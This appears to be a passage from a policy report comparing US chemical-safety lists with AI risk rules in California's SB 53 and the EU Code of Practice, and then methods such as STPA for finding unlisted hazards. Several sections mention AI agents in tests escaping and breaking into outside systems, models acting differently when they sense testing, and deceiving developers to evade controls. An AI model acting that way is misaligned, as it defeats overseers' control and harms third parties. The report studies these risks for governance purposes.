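Suokas and Pyy compared methods of analysis with real accidents, and the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) made a similar comparison for two legal lists. The CSB, which investigates industrial accidents but cannot make rules, collected 167 serious accidents in which a chemical reaction had got out of control. More than half involved chemicals outside the federal process safety rules, according to the CSB's *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002).

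### How the two agencies made their lists

In December 1984, about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a toxic chemical, escaped from a plant in Bhopal, India, and killed an estimated 2,000 people within a short time. The disaster led the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects workers, to start writing a rule for chemical plants. In 1990, Congress required OSHA to issue such a rule and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to write another to protect the public.

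The Process Safety Management standard (OSHA, 1992) applies to any process with at least a set quantity of a listed chemical, or with 10,000 pounds of flammable liquid or gas. A company with such a process must run a 14-part safety programme, which includes a hazard analysis by HAZOP or a similar method. The list determines which companies must do this analysis, but the analysis must consider all the chemical hazards of the process, not just those of the listed chemicals.

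OSHA compiled its list from older ones. For reactive chemicals, it used a 1975 publication of the National Fire Protection Association, which rated 325 chemicals for instability on a scale from 0 to 4. A chemical rated 4 can explode at normal temperature and pressure, while one rated 3 needs a strong trigger or heating in a confined space. OSHA chose chemicals rated 3 or 4, which made up 38 of the 131 distinct chemicals on its list. The association had designed the ratings to help emergency crews, and it told the CSB that they were not a sufficient basis for a regulatory list. It revised the ratings in 1991 and 1994, but OSHA did not update its list to match.

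According to EPA's website, Congress required the agency to list at least 100 substances. EPA issued its *List of Regulated Substances and Thresholds for Accidental Release Prevention* in 1994, and the rule that uses it followed in 1996. Congress had named reactivity among the properties to consider, but EPA chose not to list any substances for reactivity because it found "insufficient technical information for developing criteria for identifying reactive substances".

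EPA at first listed high explosives as a group. Explosives manufacturers sued, arguing that other agencies already regulated their products. EPA removed explosives from the list in 1998 under a settlement in which the manufacturers promised to support local emergency response, according to the CSB's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016).

### The 167 accidents

The CSB searched more than 40 sources, including government databases, technical journals and news reports, for accidents between January 1980 and June 2001. It counted sudden, uncontrolled reactions that caused deaths, injuries, significant damage, pollution or an evacuation, but left out accidents in transport, laboratories, mining and explosives manufacturing. It found 167 accidents, of which 48 killed a total of 108 people and nearly 50 affected the public outside the plant.

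The investigators then checked the chemicals in each accident against the two rules:

| Rule | Chemicals covered | Chemicals not covered | Could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| EPA | 20% | 60% | 20% |

Among the accidents that the investigators could classify, about 63% fell outside OSHA's rule (50 ÷ 80) and 75% outside EPA's (60 ÷ 80).

These figures show which chemicals the lists covered, not how well the rules worked. Many of the accidents happened before either rule existed, and the CSB asked only whether the rules would have covered the chemicals. It often did not know the quantities, which also determine whether a rule applies. The CSB drew no conclusions about trends or accident rates because the 167 cases are only a sample and the records were incomplete. OSHA's database contained 70% of the cases but did not label any as reactive, and EPA had received reports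 of only a quarter of the cases that occurred from June 1994 to June 1999.

The lists also look better given how few chemicals they name. National and international regulations list more than 200,000 chemicals, yet OSHA's 131, together with flammable liquids and gases, accounted for at least 30% of the accidents. OSHA had picked out some unusually dangerous substances, but most of the accidents involved other chemicals.

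A longer list of the same kind would have helped only partly. After an explosion in 1995 killed five workers at Napp Technologies in New Jersey, six labour unions petitioned OSHA to cover reactive chemicals better and proposed adding those rated 1 and 2 to the list. By the CSB's figures, a list of all chemicals rated 1 to 4 would have covered those involved in about 42% of the accidents. Another 21% involved chemicals rated 0, meaning normally stable even in a fire, and 36% involved chemicals with no published rating.

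### Why a list of substances misses reactions

At Whitehall Leather in Michigan, a shift supervisor had only ever received deliveries of "pickle acid", the workers' name for ferrous sulphate. When a truck brought sodium hydrosulphide one night in June 1999, the supervisor assumed it was the usual load and sent the driver to the usual tank. The two chemicals reacted to form hydrogen sulphide, a toxic gas, which killed the driver. Neither chemical was on OSHA's list or had an instability rating.

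Contact between chemicals that should have been kept apart caused 36% of the accidents. Regulators can't simply list such pairs because there are too many possible ones. A set of *n* substances has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the 325 chemicals in the 1975 publication make 52,650 pairs, and 200,000 chemicals make about 20 billion. The explosion at Napp probably needed three ingredients, because water got into a blender that held aluminium powder and sodium hydrosulphite.

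Runaway reactions caused another 35%. In a runaway, a reaction produces heat faster than the cooling system and surroundings remove it, and the rising temperature usually speeds the reaction up further. Whether this happens depends partly on the equipment. A tank that is twice as large in every dimension holds eight times as much reacting material but has only four times as much surface to lose heat through. A mixture that is safe in a small tank may therefore run away in a large one.

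Even for listed chemicals, the danger depends on conditions such as concentration. Concept Sciences, a company in Pennsylvania, was making a 50% solution of hydroxylamine, which is on OSHA's list. In February 1999 the solution in one tank reached 86%, around the concentration at which hydroxylamine can explode. It exploded and killed five people.

A single plant has far fewer combinations of chemicals to check than the whole industry does. A plant with 20 substances has 190 pairs, and its engineers can check each pair in a table called an interaction matrix. Seven of the nine companies that answered this part of the CSB's survey used such a matrix. The engineers also know the plant's temperatures, quantities and equipment, which a national regulator does not.

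Published literature described the hazards in more than 90% of the accidents. The CSB had information on causes for only 37 of them. Poor identification or evaluation of hazards contributed to more than 60% of those 37, and only one involved a previously unknown hazard. In most of these accidents, then, companies had not applied existing knowledge to their particular plants.

### Models, tools and settings

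AI threat lists avoid part of this problem because they name harmful outcomes rather than ingredients. The category "cyberattacks" covers any combination of model, tools and user that produces a cyberattack. A chemical list that included ferrous sulphate would have covered the tank at Whitehall, but someone would have had to think of listing it.

AI frameworks resemble the chemical rules more closely in their thresholds and tests. A capability threshold treats danger mainly as a property of the model, much as an instability rating treats it as a property of a substance. But in Anthropic's cyber tests, the harm also depended on the disabled filters and the open internet connection. The flattering version of GPT-4o was also more dangerous for a person in crisis than for someone who wanted help with a spreadsheet.

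An AI company could make a similar interaction matrix for each test or product, with the model's abilities on one side and its tools, permissions and likely users on the other. This would be most practical inside the company, where staff control the setting, because after release customers connect the model to systems its developer has never seen. AI developers also have no equivalent of chemists' handbooks of known reactions. Chemists can measure the heat from a small sample, but a model may behave differently in response to signs that it is being tested.

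### The explosion in West, Texas

The West Fertilizer Company sold farm supplies in West, a Texas city of about 2,800 people. On the evening of 17 April 2013, its wood-framed fertiliser building caught fire. About 20 minutes after the fire was first reported, about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate exploded, killing 12 emergency responders and three members of the public and injuring more than 260 people. The building had held 40 to 60 tons of the compound, mostly in plywood bins. Another 100 tons were in a railcar, and tanks nearby held 17 tons of anhydrous ammonia.

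Ammonium nitrate was on neither list, although explosions of it in Germany in 1921 and Texas City in 1947 had each killed more than 500 people. It also had an instability rating of 3, the level at which OSHA had chosen to list chemicals. EPA considered reactive substances of this type in 1993 but put off a decision. OSHA considered adding ammonium nitrate in the late 1990s but gave up because of "resource constraints and other priorities", according to the CSB. The West explosion is better evidence that regulators can leave a well-known danger off a list for decades, but only weak evidence that lists cannot capture reactive hazards, since one more entry would have covered ammonium nitrate.

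However, adding another chemical to OSHA's list would not have been enough to bring West Fertilizer under the rule. OSHA exempted retailers, which it then defined as businesses that earned more than half their income from direct sales to end users. West Fertilizer qualified because it sold mainly to farmers. The exemption already kept its ammonia outside the rule, even though ammonia was on the list and the company held more than three times the threshold quantity.

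EPA's rule did apply to the ammonia, so the company had an emergency plan for a leak. Its hazard review mentioned toxic releases, equipment failure and earthquakes, but not fire or explosion. The ammonia tanks withstood the blast, according to a retailers' association statement quoted by the Texas Farm Bureau. The CSB thinks a full analysis under OSHA's rule would probably have drawn attention to how close the tanks stood to the ammonium nitrate. Reviewing a listed chemical can thus reveal the hazard of an unlisted one, but only if the company looks beyond the chemical that triggered the review.

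A separate OSHA rule on explosives did cover the storage of ammonium nitrate, but as late as 2014 the fertiliser industry reported that its staff hardly realised the rule applied to them, according to DTN's *OSHA Shortfalls Seen in West, Texas* (2016). OSHA issued guidance to its inspectors in December 2014. In July 2015 it tried to narrow the retail exemption, then delayed enforcement until at least October 2016 while retailers fought the change. The Texas Tribune (2016) reported that the CSB also found the Texas legislature's response "not entirely adequate".

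In January 2016 the CSB asked EPA to list ammonium nitrate, and asked OSHA either to list it or to clarify the explosives rule. Seven years later EPA replied that it intended to evaluate the idea in a future action, according to the CSB's *Status Change Summary* (2023). As of November 2025, EPA's list still contained only toxic and flammable substances, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the federal code, *List of substances*. Anyone may petition EPA to add a substance that could reasonably be expected to cause death or injury in an accidental release. Ammonium nitrate plainly fits that description, but it stays off the list until EPA decides to add it.

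### General duty clauses

Both agencies can also act against dangers that are not on their lists. Under OSHA's general duty clause, employers must keep workplaces free from "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. To punish a violation, OSHA has to show that the hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to kill or seriously injure someone, and that there was a feasible way to reduce it.

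Proving that a hazard was recognised is often difficult. OSHA can use an industry standard as proof, but in 2001 it told the CSB that it knew of no agreed standard for managing reactive hazards. Because the clause covers only recognised hazards, it suits dangers that experts had documented but regulators had left off a list, as in most of the 167 accidents. It offers little protection against harms that nobody has foreseen.

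EPA's general duty clause obliges owners of sites with extremely hazardous substances to identify hazards, keep the site safe and limit the consequences of any release. EPA can enforce it before or after an accident. According to the CSB, by 2002 EPA had issued only one emergency order under the clause for a reactive hazard. EPA later objected that the CSB had misdescribed how the agency used the clause, and cited a Senate report that supports applying it to reactive substances. But EPA did not use the clause against West Fertilizer, even after the explosion.

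OSHA nevertheless decided against a wider rule. Its head, John Henshaw, said the agency would rely on guidance and the general duty clause for reactive hazards outside its standard. In EHS Today's *Reactive Chemical Hazards*, the official who coordinated the standard was asked how often OSHA had enforced the clause in such cases and said the question was very difficult to answer. The CSB's board voted unanimously to call OSHA's response unacceptable, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *US CSB continues to call for stronger rules on reactive chemicals*.

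The CSB had called lists of chemicals "an inadequate approach" to reactive hazards, but after West it asked for another chemical to be added to them. These positions are compatible, because a company that holds more than the threshold quantity of a listed chemical has to analyse its hazards and plan for accidents, and an inspector can check the quantity without proving what the company knew. EPA also says the law requires it to name individual substances, so it may need new powers from Congress to regulate reactive chemicals as a class.

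### Industry's objections to a wider rule

In 1996 the main chemical and oil trade associations opposed the unions' petition. They told OSHA that its standard was already effective and that expanding it would greatly raise costs, especially for small businesses, for little benefit. They had looked at several other ways to regulate reactive chemicals and concluded that each was technically difficult and expensive.

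Fertiliser retailers made a similar complaint about the narrower exemption. They estimated that it would have brought more than 3,800 sites under OSHA's rule at a cost of more than $100 million, or about $26,000 per site, and said it would not make anyone safer. The estimate is the industry's own and concerns ammonia, so it does not show what a general rule on reactivity would cost.

The technical objection is stronger. A test based on heat can cover mixtures that nobody has listed, but the CSB conceded that it could miss an unexpected ingredient or catalyst, which is how some of the worst accidents begin. In 2002 New Jersey was considering such a test. Its rule would apply to any process whose reaction could release 100 calories per gram, if the quantity was large enough to cause a damaging blast 100 metres away.

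The alternative is to make companies evaluate their processes first, and then to regulate the processes that could cause a catastrophe. This deals with combinations directly, but it requires expertise that small firms and inspectors may lack. It could also create the uncertainty about scope that troubled biologists. The CSB suggested using objective criteria, such as a company's industry or accident history, to decide who must do the evaluation. It also suggested exempting plants that could prove their worst realistic accident would not be catastrophic.

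EHS Today's *Reactive Chemical Hazards* (2002) reports that both industry and unions praised the CSB's proposals early on, so companies did not object to every form of wider coverage. The CSB's study supports the companies' objections on one point, because the CSB never estimated how many of the 167 accidents a new rule would have prevented. But companies could have looked up nearly all of the hazards, which undermines the claim that a wider rule would bring little benefit. The consultancy Primatech reports that a later accident, at a company called Optima, also involved a reactive chemical that neither rule covered.

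## Closed and open definitions of risk in California and the European Union

The two US chemical rules paired closed lists with general duties that regulators seldom used against reactive hazards. The legal texts that now govern AI safety frameworks in California and the European Union differ in how they treat risks they don't name. California's law has a closed definition of the risks it covers, while the EU's code of practice names four risks and also commits companies to search for others.

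### California's definition of catastrophic risk

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. A database entry, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), reproduces the text. The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing "catastrophic risk", which has three elements:

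- **Contribution.** There is a foreseeable and material risk that the company's development, storage, use or deployment of a model will materially contribute to the harm.
- **Scale.** The harm is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property, and it arises from a single incident.
- **Conduct.** In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

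A danger must meet all three conditions, much as research had to match both lists in the 2012 biology policy. The law also excludes risks from information already public in a similar form, from lawful federal government activity, and from other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage.

California's definition excludes manipulation, however many voters a model misleads. It also excludes a thousand deaths that each result from a separate conversation, because no single incident reaches the threshold. A cyberattack that a criminal directs with a model's help also seems to fall outside the definition, because the law covers cyberattacks only when they lack "meaningful" human oversight. Such human-directed attacks are the main cyber scenario in OpenAI's framework. A criminal who starts an AI agent and leaves it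 to work alone might not be exercising meaningful oversight, but a court would have to decide.

Legislators changed the definition as the bill progressed. An early analysis by a California State Assembly committee gives the threshold as more than 100 deaths, so the final threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries covers more incidents. Other amendments narrowed the bill. According to a later Assembly analysis, they added the exemptions and merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk.

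The definition of catastrophic risk also limits SB 53's whistleblower protections. The law protects employees who work on such risks if they report a serious danger "resulting from a catastrophic risk" or a violation of the law itself. An employee who wanted to report that a model was manipulating users would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower protections.

The law also does not provide for regular review of the dangers it covers. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This review does not include the definition of catastrophic risk, so legislators would have to add any new danger on their own initiative.

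A company may still write about other harms in its framework, but SB 53 does not require it to look for them. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, so a company may avoid extra promises that could create new liabilities. But the law defines a framework as a set of procedures for catastrophic risk, so a court might decide that promises about other harms are not part of the framework and are therefore unenforceable.

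### The European list and the duty to search

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to do this. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signing is voluntary and that companies can show in other ways that they comply with the Act.

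The part on severe risks, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, specifies four that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

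Signatories must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code's illustrative list includes major accidents, discrimination, concentration of power, and harm to public mental health, the environment and democratic processes.

In this search, companies must consider three kinds of information. The first is general evidence, such as evidence from research papers, incident databases, forecasts, or interviews with experts and members of the public. The second is evidence about the model and similar ones, including serious incidents, near misses and monitoring after release. The third is anything relevant that the European AI Office, its Scientific Panel or an initiative endorsed by the Office has communicated. The AI Office, which enforces the rules for these models, can therefore alert companies to a new danger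 without amending the Code.

However, a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. The first condition resembles OpenAI's requirement that a risk be "net new". If older and weaker models can cause the same harm, a company can argue that the risk is not systemic. The experts who chaired the drafting of the chapter want the Commission to confirm that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier.

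### How an unlisted risk would enter a framework

Suppose that a company is about to release a model and has noticed that long conversations with an earlier version deepened some users' delusions. This is not one of the four specified risks. Under the Code, it could enter the company's framework as follows:

1. **Gather evidence.** Staff collect the reports from users, look for similar incidents at other companies and consult psychiatrists or patients.
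2. **List the candidate.** They add the danger to a list of possible systemic risks, under public health.
3. **Examine its nature and sources.** They ask whether it depends on advanced capabilities, how far it could spread and what contributes to it, such as a talent for persuasion or a very large number of users.
4. **Decide whether it is systemic.** If it is, the company must treat it as an identified risk. If not, the process ends here.
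5. **Write scenarios and model the risk.** Staff describe how the harm might happen, then trace the path from the model to the harm in more detail.
6. **Test and estimate.** They run evaluations, which must include open-ended testing, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm is.
7. **Set a limit.** The company updates its framework with measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. If levels don't suit the risk, it can choose other criteria, an option that the Code does not allow for the four specified risks.
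8. **Act on the result.** If the risk is unacceptable after allowing a safety margin, the company must add protections and reassess, and hold back or withdraw the model as necessary.

The company then describes the process and its results in a report to the AI Office. It has to repeat the assessment if later events seriously undermine its reasons for considering the model safe.

An unlisted risk might not get this far, for two reasons. The company itself makes the decision at the fourth step, and the Code requires open-ended testing only at the sixth, to better understand a risk the company has already identified. These tests may well reveal something unexpected, which staff could use in the next search for risks. But the Code does not clearly require open-ended red teaming before risks are identified, the practice that Stelling and colleagues looked for in company frameworks.

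Even so, the Code goes well beyond what most companies had promised voluntarily. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the Code could meaningfully improve safety if enough companies adopt it. Companies can start from a sample framework published by METR, which is based mainly on the Code and makes risk identification the first step.

### Three harms under both texts

The table shows how both texts apply to emotional harm to chatbot users, to tests that, like those of 2026, reach external systems, and to a gradual loss of human influence over institutions. In the last case, governments and businesses hand more and more decisions to AI systems until people can no longer steer the institutions that govern them.

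| Harm | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional harm to chatbot users | No. It matches none of the named conduct and usually does not arise from "a single incident" | Possibly. "Public mental health" is an example, but the risk must be "specific to high-impact capabilities" |
| A test that reaches outside systems | Yes, if the foreseeable harm is large enough. The conduct could be "a cyberattack" without human oversight, or "evading the control" of the developer | Yes, under loss of control, if people cannot "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" |
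| Gradual loss of human influence over institutions | No. It has no single incident and need not involve any named conduct | Possibly. "Democratic processes" and "concentration of power" are examples, but the risk must stem from the company's model |

SB 53 handles the tests better than its narrow wording might suggest. It covers the development and use of a model as well as its release, and it does not require a malicious user. Its definition concerns what could foreseeably happen, which matters because the known damage in 2026 was far below $1 billion. After several escapes in one summer, a company would struggle to argue that a more destructive one was unforeseeable.

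In Europe, signatories to the Code agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. But *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers think a research exemption puts testing beyond the reach of the AI Act, the law behind the Code. If they are right, signatories have promised more than the Act can require of them.

Of the Code's three answers, the one on institutions is the weakest. Its definition of loss of control covers people losing control of a model, but not of a government that relies on many models. A company could consider this wider danger under the Code's reference to "society as a whole", and the Code mentions risks that compound or are hard to reverse. But each company assesses only its own models, and any of them could truthfully report that its latest release adds little to the danger. Kasirzadeh's accumulative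 path poses the same difficulty for company frameworks.

### The search duty in practice

In 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying the Code created legal uncertainties and went beyond the AI Act. The European Commission says most providers of the most advanced models have signed the Code and are putting it into practice.

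There is little public evidence that the search has added anything to companies' lists. OpenAI's legal framework of May 2026 lists the four specified risks and no others. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that the company explained in July how its practices match the Code. The other large developers' lists, described at the start, also include little that clearly falls outside the four. Automated AI research, for example, comes under the Code's definition of loss of control.

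This is weak evidence that companies have not searched for other risks, because they send their full reports to the AI Office and publish summaries only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. A company could have identified a fifth risk, or considered and rejected others, without the public knowing.

The AI Office can see those reports, and since 2 August 2026 it has had powers to enforce the rules. It can demand information, test models, order companies to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

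The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that a company that fails to answer can receive a second request and then a fine.

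In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the models that had broken into outside organisations. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to Constantin's summary of the report. The news agency report *KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026) also says the Commission demanded information from the two companies.

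The topics that Virkkunen described in August did not include the search for unlisted risks. The Office may have asked about it anyway, since Mätzler notes that providers of the most advanced models received extra questions about their systemic-risk duties. But the first public dispute concerns incidents that had already happened, and two of the specified risks, cyberattacks and loss of control, largely cover those incidents.

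Reviewing how thoroughly each company has searched would take many experts. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. The chapter's chairs had recommended 100 staff for the Office's safety unit and 200 in total to implement the Act. A Pour Demain report, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calls for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose AI by 2030.

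### Duties to report incidents

If a search misses a danger, an incident may be the first sign of it. Both texts require companies to report serious incidents, but California's narrow definition of risk also narrows its reporting duty.

| Incident | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days, if it meets the definition of a catastrophic risk | 2 days |
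| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model | 15 days, if theft of or tampering with a model causes death or injury, or if a catastrophic risk materialises | 5 days |
| Death | 15 days, if it results from a stolen or altered model, loss of control or a catastrophic risk | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health | 15 days, for bodily injury with one of the same causes | 15 days |
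| A model deceives its developer to get around controls | 15 days, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it | No separate category |

In California, companies report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, and the deadlines run from when the incident is discovered. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Under the Code, the deadlines run from when a company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The company then updates an unresolved case at least every four weeks and files a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

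A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot could therefore require a report in Europe within ten days. California would probably not require one, because nobody had stolen the model or lost control of it. According to the Assembly's analysis, legislators deliberately limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm. Companies therefore don't have to report every minor fault, but the state may not learn about near misses, which engineers use to find hazards before anyone gets hurt.

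The European duty covers more, but its limits are unclear. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in, but did not file a report after independent researchers said OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempted attack. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which reported the omission, notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the Hugging Face incident reportable but warn that future ones may not be.

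New York was still considering its own law, the RAISE Act, when California passed SB 53, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law. Like SB 53, it relies on a threshold of harm and named kinds of conduct, but it gives developers 72 hours, rather than California's 15 days, to report a safety incident.

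### Fair notice and the duty to search

Lawmakers have good reasons to prefer a closed definition when they attach penalties to it. One is fair notice, the principle that people should be able to know in advance what the law requires of them. SB 53 applies this principle to which companies it covers. The Department of Technology must favour definitions that are simple, that a developer can apply before training a model and that outsiders can verify. The same reasoning supports a short list of risks, because a company can check whether its model helps with nerve agents but can't be sure it has thought of every danger to "society as a whole".

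A closed duty is also easier to enforce. California's Attorney General has to persuade a court that a company broke the law, and a court can establish whether more than 50 people died in one incident. A court would have more trouble deciding whether a search was "appropriate", which the Code uses throughout and defines as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose". Chemical regulators had similar trouble proving violations of the general duty clause.

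The third reason is the burden on companies. Under the Code, every systemic risk a company identifies leads to more scenarios, tests, limits and reports. This discourages an honest search for risks, because a company that finds a fifth risk takes on more work than a competitor that reports only four.

These arguments are stronger against punishing a company for failing to foresee a harm than against requiring it to search for risks, because an inspector can check a search without knowing what it missed. The inspector can ask for the list of risks considered, the evidence that staff consulted and the reasons for rejecting any risk on the list. The Code already requires companies to describe their identification process to the AI Office and to provide records of key decisions on request. These records would also make it harder for a company to ignore a danger that its staff had noted.

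Signatories must also define who is responsible for managing systemic risk. This duty can seem as vague as a duty to search, but the Code makes it more precise by listing arrangements that are presumed to satisfy it. At larger companies, for example, the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the duty further and supplies a detailed checklist. The Code contains no similar presumption for risk identification, so the AI Office and the companies still have to work out what counts as an adequate search.

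Companies could treat a checklist as a formality. The hospital and engineering teams followed systematic methods and still missed many hazards, so a company that follows a procedure may still miss the main dangers. But a closed definition would not help companies find those dangers either. California could keep its definition of catastrophic risk and separately require companies to publish how they look for other harms, fining them only if they fail to search or misdescribe the search. Companies would then know in advance what they had to do.

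## Methods for finding risks that are not on a list

A duty to search for unlisted risks achieves little unless companies have good ways to search. Analysts can analyze a system on paper, testers can probe a model without a fixed set of harm categories, and developers can study what happens once people use their products. Researchers have developed all three approaches in some detail but tested some more thoroughly than others.

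### Tracing unsafe decisions with STPA

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed in the early 2000s. Unlike FMEA and HAZOP, it treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every part works as intended. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four steps:

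1. Analysts name the losses, meaning any harm, damage or cost that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. They then describe the hazards, which in STPA are states of the system that would lead to a loss under the worst conditions. Each hazard, turned around, gives a constraint: "the chatbot encourages a suicidal user" becomes "the chatbot must not encourage a suicidal user".
2. They draw a diagram of who controls what. It shows each controller (a person, a team or a program), the commands it gives and the feedback it gets.
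3. For every command, they ask how it could be unsafe. A controller might fail to act, act in a way that causes a hazard, act at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or carry on for too long or too short a time.
4. They trace the causes, asking why a sensible controller might make each of these mistakes.

Suppose that a company is deciding whether to release an update to its chatbot. One loss is serious harm to a user's mental health, and one hazard is a chatbot that strengthens a user's delusions. A release committee controls whether the update reaches the public. Its feedback consists of test scores, ratings from a small trial and the impressions of expert testers. For the command "release the update", the last two steps might produce this:

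| How the decision could be unsafe | Result | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| The committee holds the update back | Users keep an older version that responds badly in a crisis | The committee assumes that delay is always safe |
| The committee releases it, which causes a hazard | The chatbot agrees with users' delusions | Trial users rate agreeable answers highly, and no test measures flattery |
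| The committee releases it too early | Testers' doubts arrive after the launch | The schedule allows no time for written comments |
| The committee leaves it in service too long | More users come to harm | Complaints go to customer support, which does not report to the committee |

The second row closely matches what happened with GPT-4o in April 2025. Such a row is easy to fill in afterwards, so the example doesn't prove that OpenAI would have found the problem this way. But it does show that the method directs attention to questions such as what the committee knew. A test of what the model can do would not have led anyone to ask that. An FMEA of the same release might list a crashed server or a broken filter, but neither played a part in the GPT-4o case.

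STPA can also cover harms that are hard to measure. *E-LENS* (2025) includes fairness and reputation among the possible losses, and *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) advises analysts to start by listing everyone affected and what they value. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives two constraints, that safeguards must always match a model's actual abilities and that the system must detect any mismatch. AISI's outdated risk judgement in July 2026 broke the first constraint.

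### How STPA compares with older methods

Most comparisons favour STPA, but few are independent of the people who developed it. Teikari describes a master's thesis on a shutdown system at the Darlington nuclear plant in Canada. Engineers had already analysed the system with FMEA. The student found more hazards, failure modes and causes with STPA, but none of the additions was particularly significant. MIT and the Japanese space agency applied STPA to an unmanned cargo spacecraft. They found every cause identified in an earlier fault tree analysis, in which engineers reason backwards from a failure, and others such as delayed commands and delayed feedback.

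The most striking result comes from the Electric Power Research Institute, which had analysts apply several methods to a reactor design without telling them that an accident had already happened at a plant of that design. Only the STPA analysis included the accident scenario. However, Teikari's source for this is an introduction to STPA by Nancy Leveson, who created the method, and her colleagues. One accident is also a small sample. None of these comparisons measured validity against dozens of accidents, as Suokas and Pyy did for HAZOP and FMEA.

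For frontier AI, Mylius found that STPA can expose causes that unstructured analysis may miss. He also cites a pilot study at Google, where two engineers spent five months working part-time to analyse the reliability of a service. They found defects, and finding these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

That is modest for a large company, but few people have the skills. According to Teikari's comparison, an STPA needs only one analyst, while HAZOP and FMEA need about four people, but the STPA analyst needs more expertise in the method. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes using language models to speed up the last two steps. Such tools also need checking. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that performs STPA and identifies hazards such as a tampered system description that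 steers the analysis.

STPA still starts from a list, but the items are losses, which are broader than the threats in a safety framework. A short list can therefore cover many routes to harm. For example, "users die" covers suicide, poisoning and a cyberattack on a hospital. But a company that lists only its own losses, such as theft of its code, could analyse every command carefully and never consider its users. Analysts also have to think of the causes themselves. The chemists who introduced chlorofluorocarbons would surely have counted human deaths as a loss, but they could not have learned from a diagram of a refrigerator factory that the chemicals would damage the ozone layer.

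### Estimating risks that have no track record

STPA does not identify which of a company's hazards are most likely. Nuclear and aerospace engineers estimate this through probabilistic risk assessment, in which they break an accident into a chain of events and combine the events' probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) warns that the classical method assumes engineers can specify most failures in advance, which makes it a poor fit for language models working in open-ended settings.

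Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, try to find unlisted risks by searching more widely before calculating anything. They divide a system into four kinds of "aspect": what it can do, what it knows, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it affects. Assessors take one aspect at a time, imagine it at its highest plausible level while everything else stays the same, and ask what new harms become possible.

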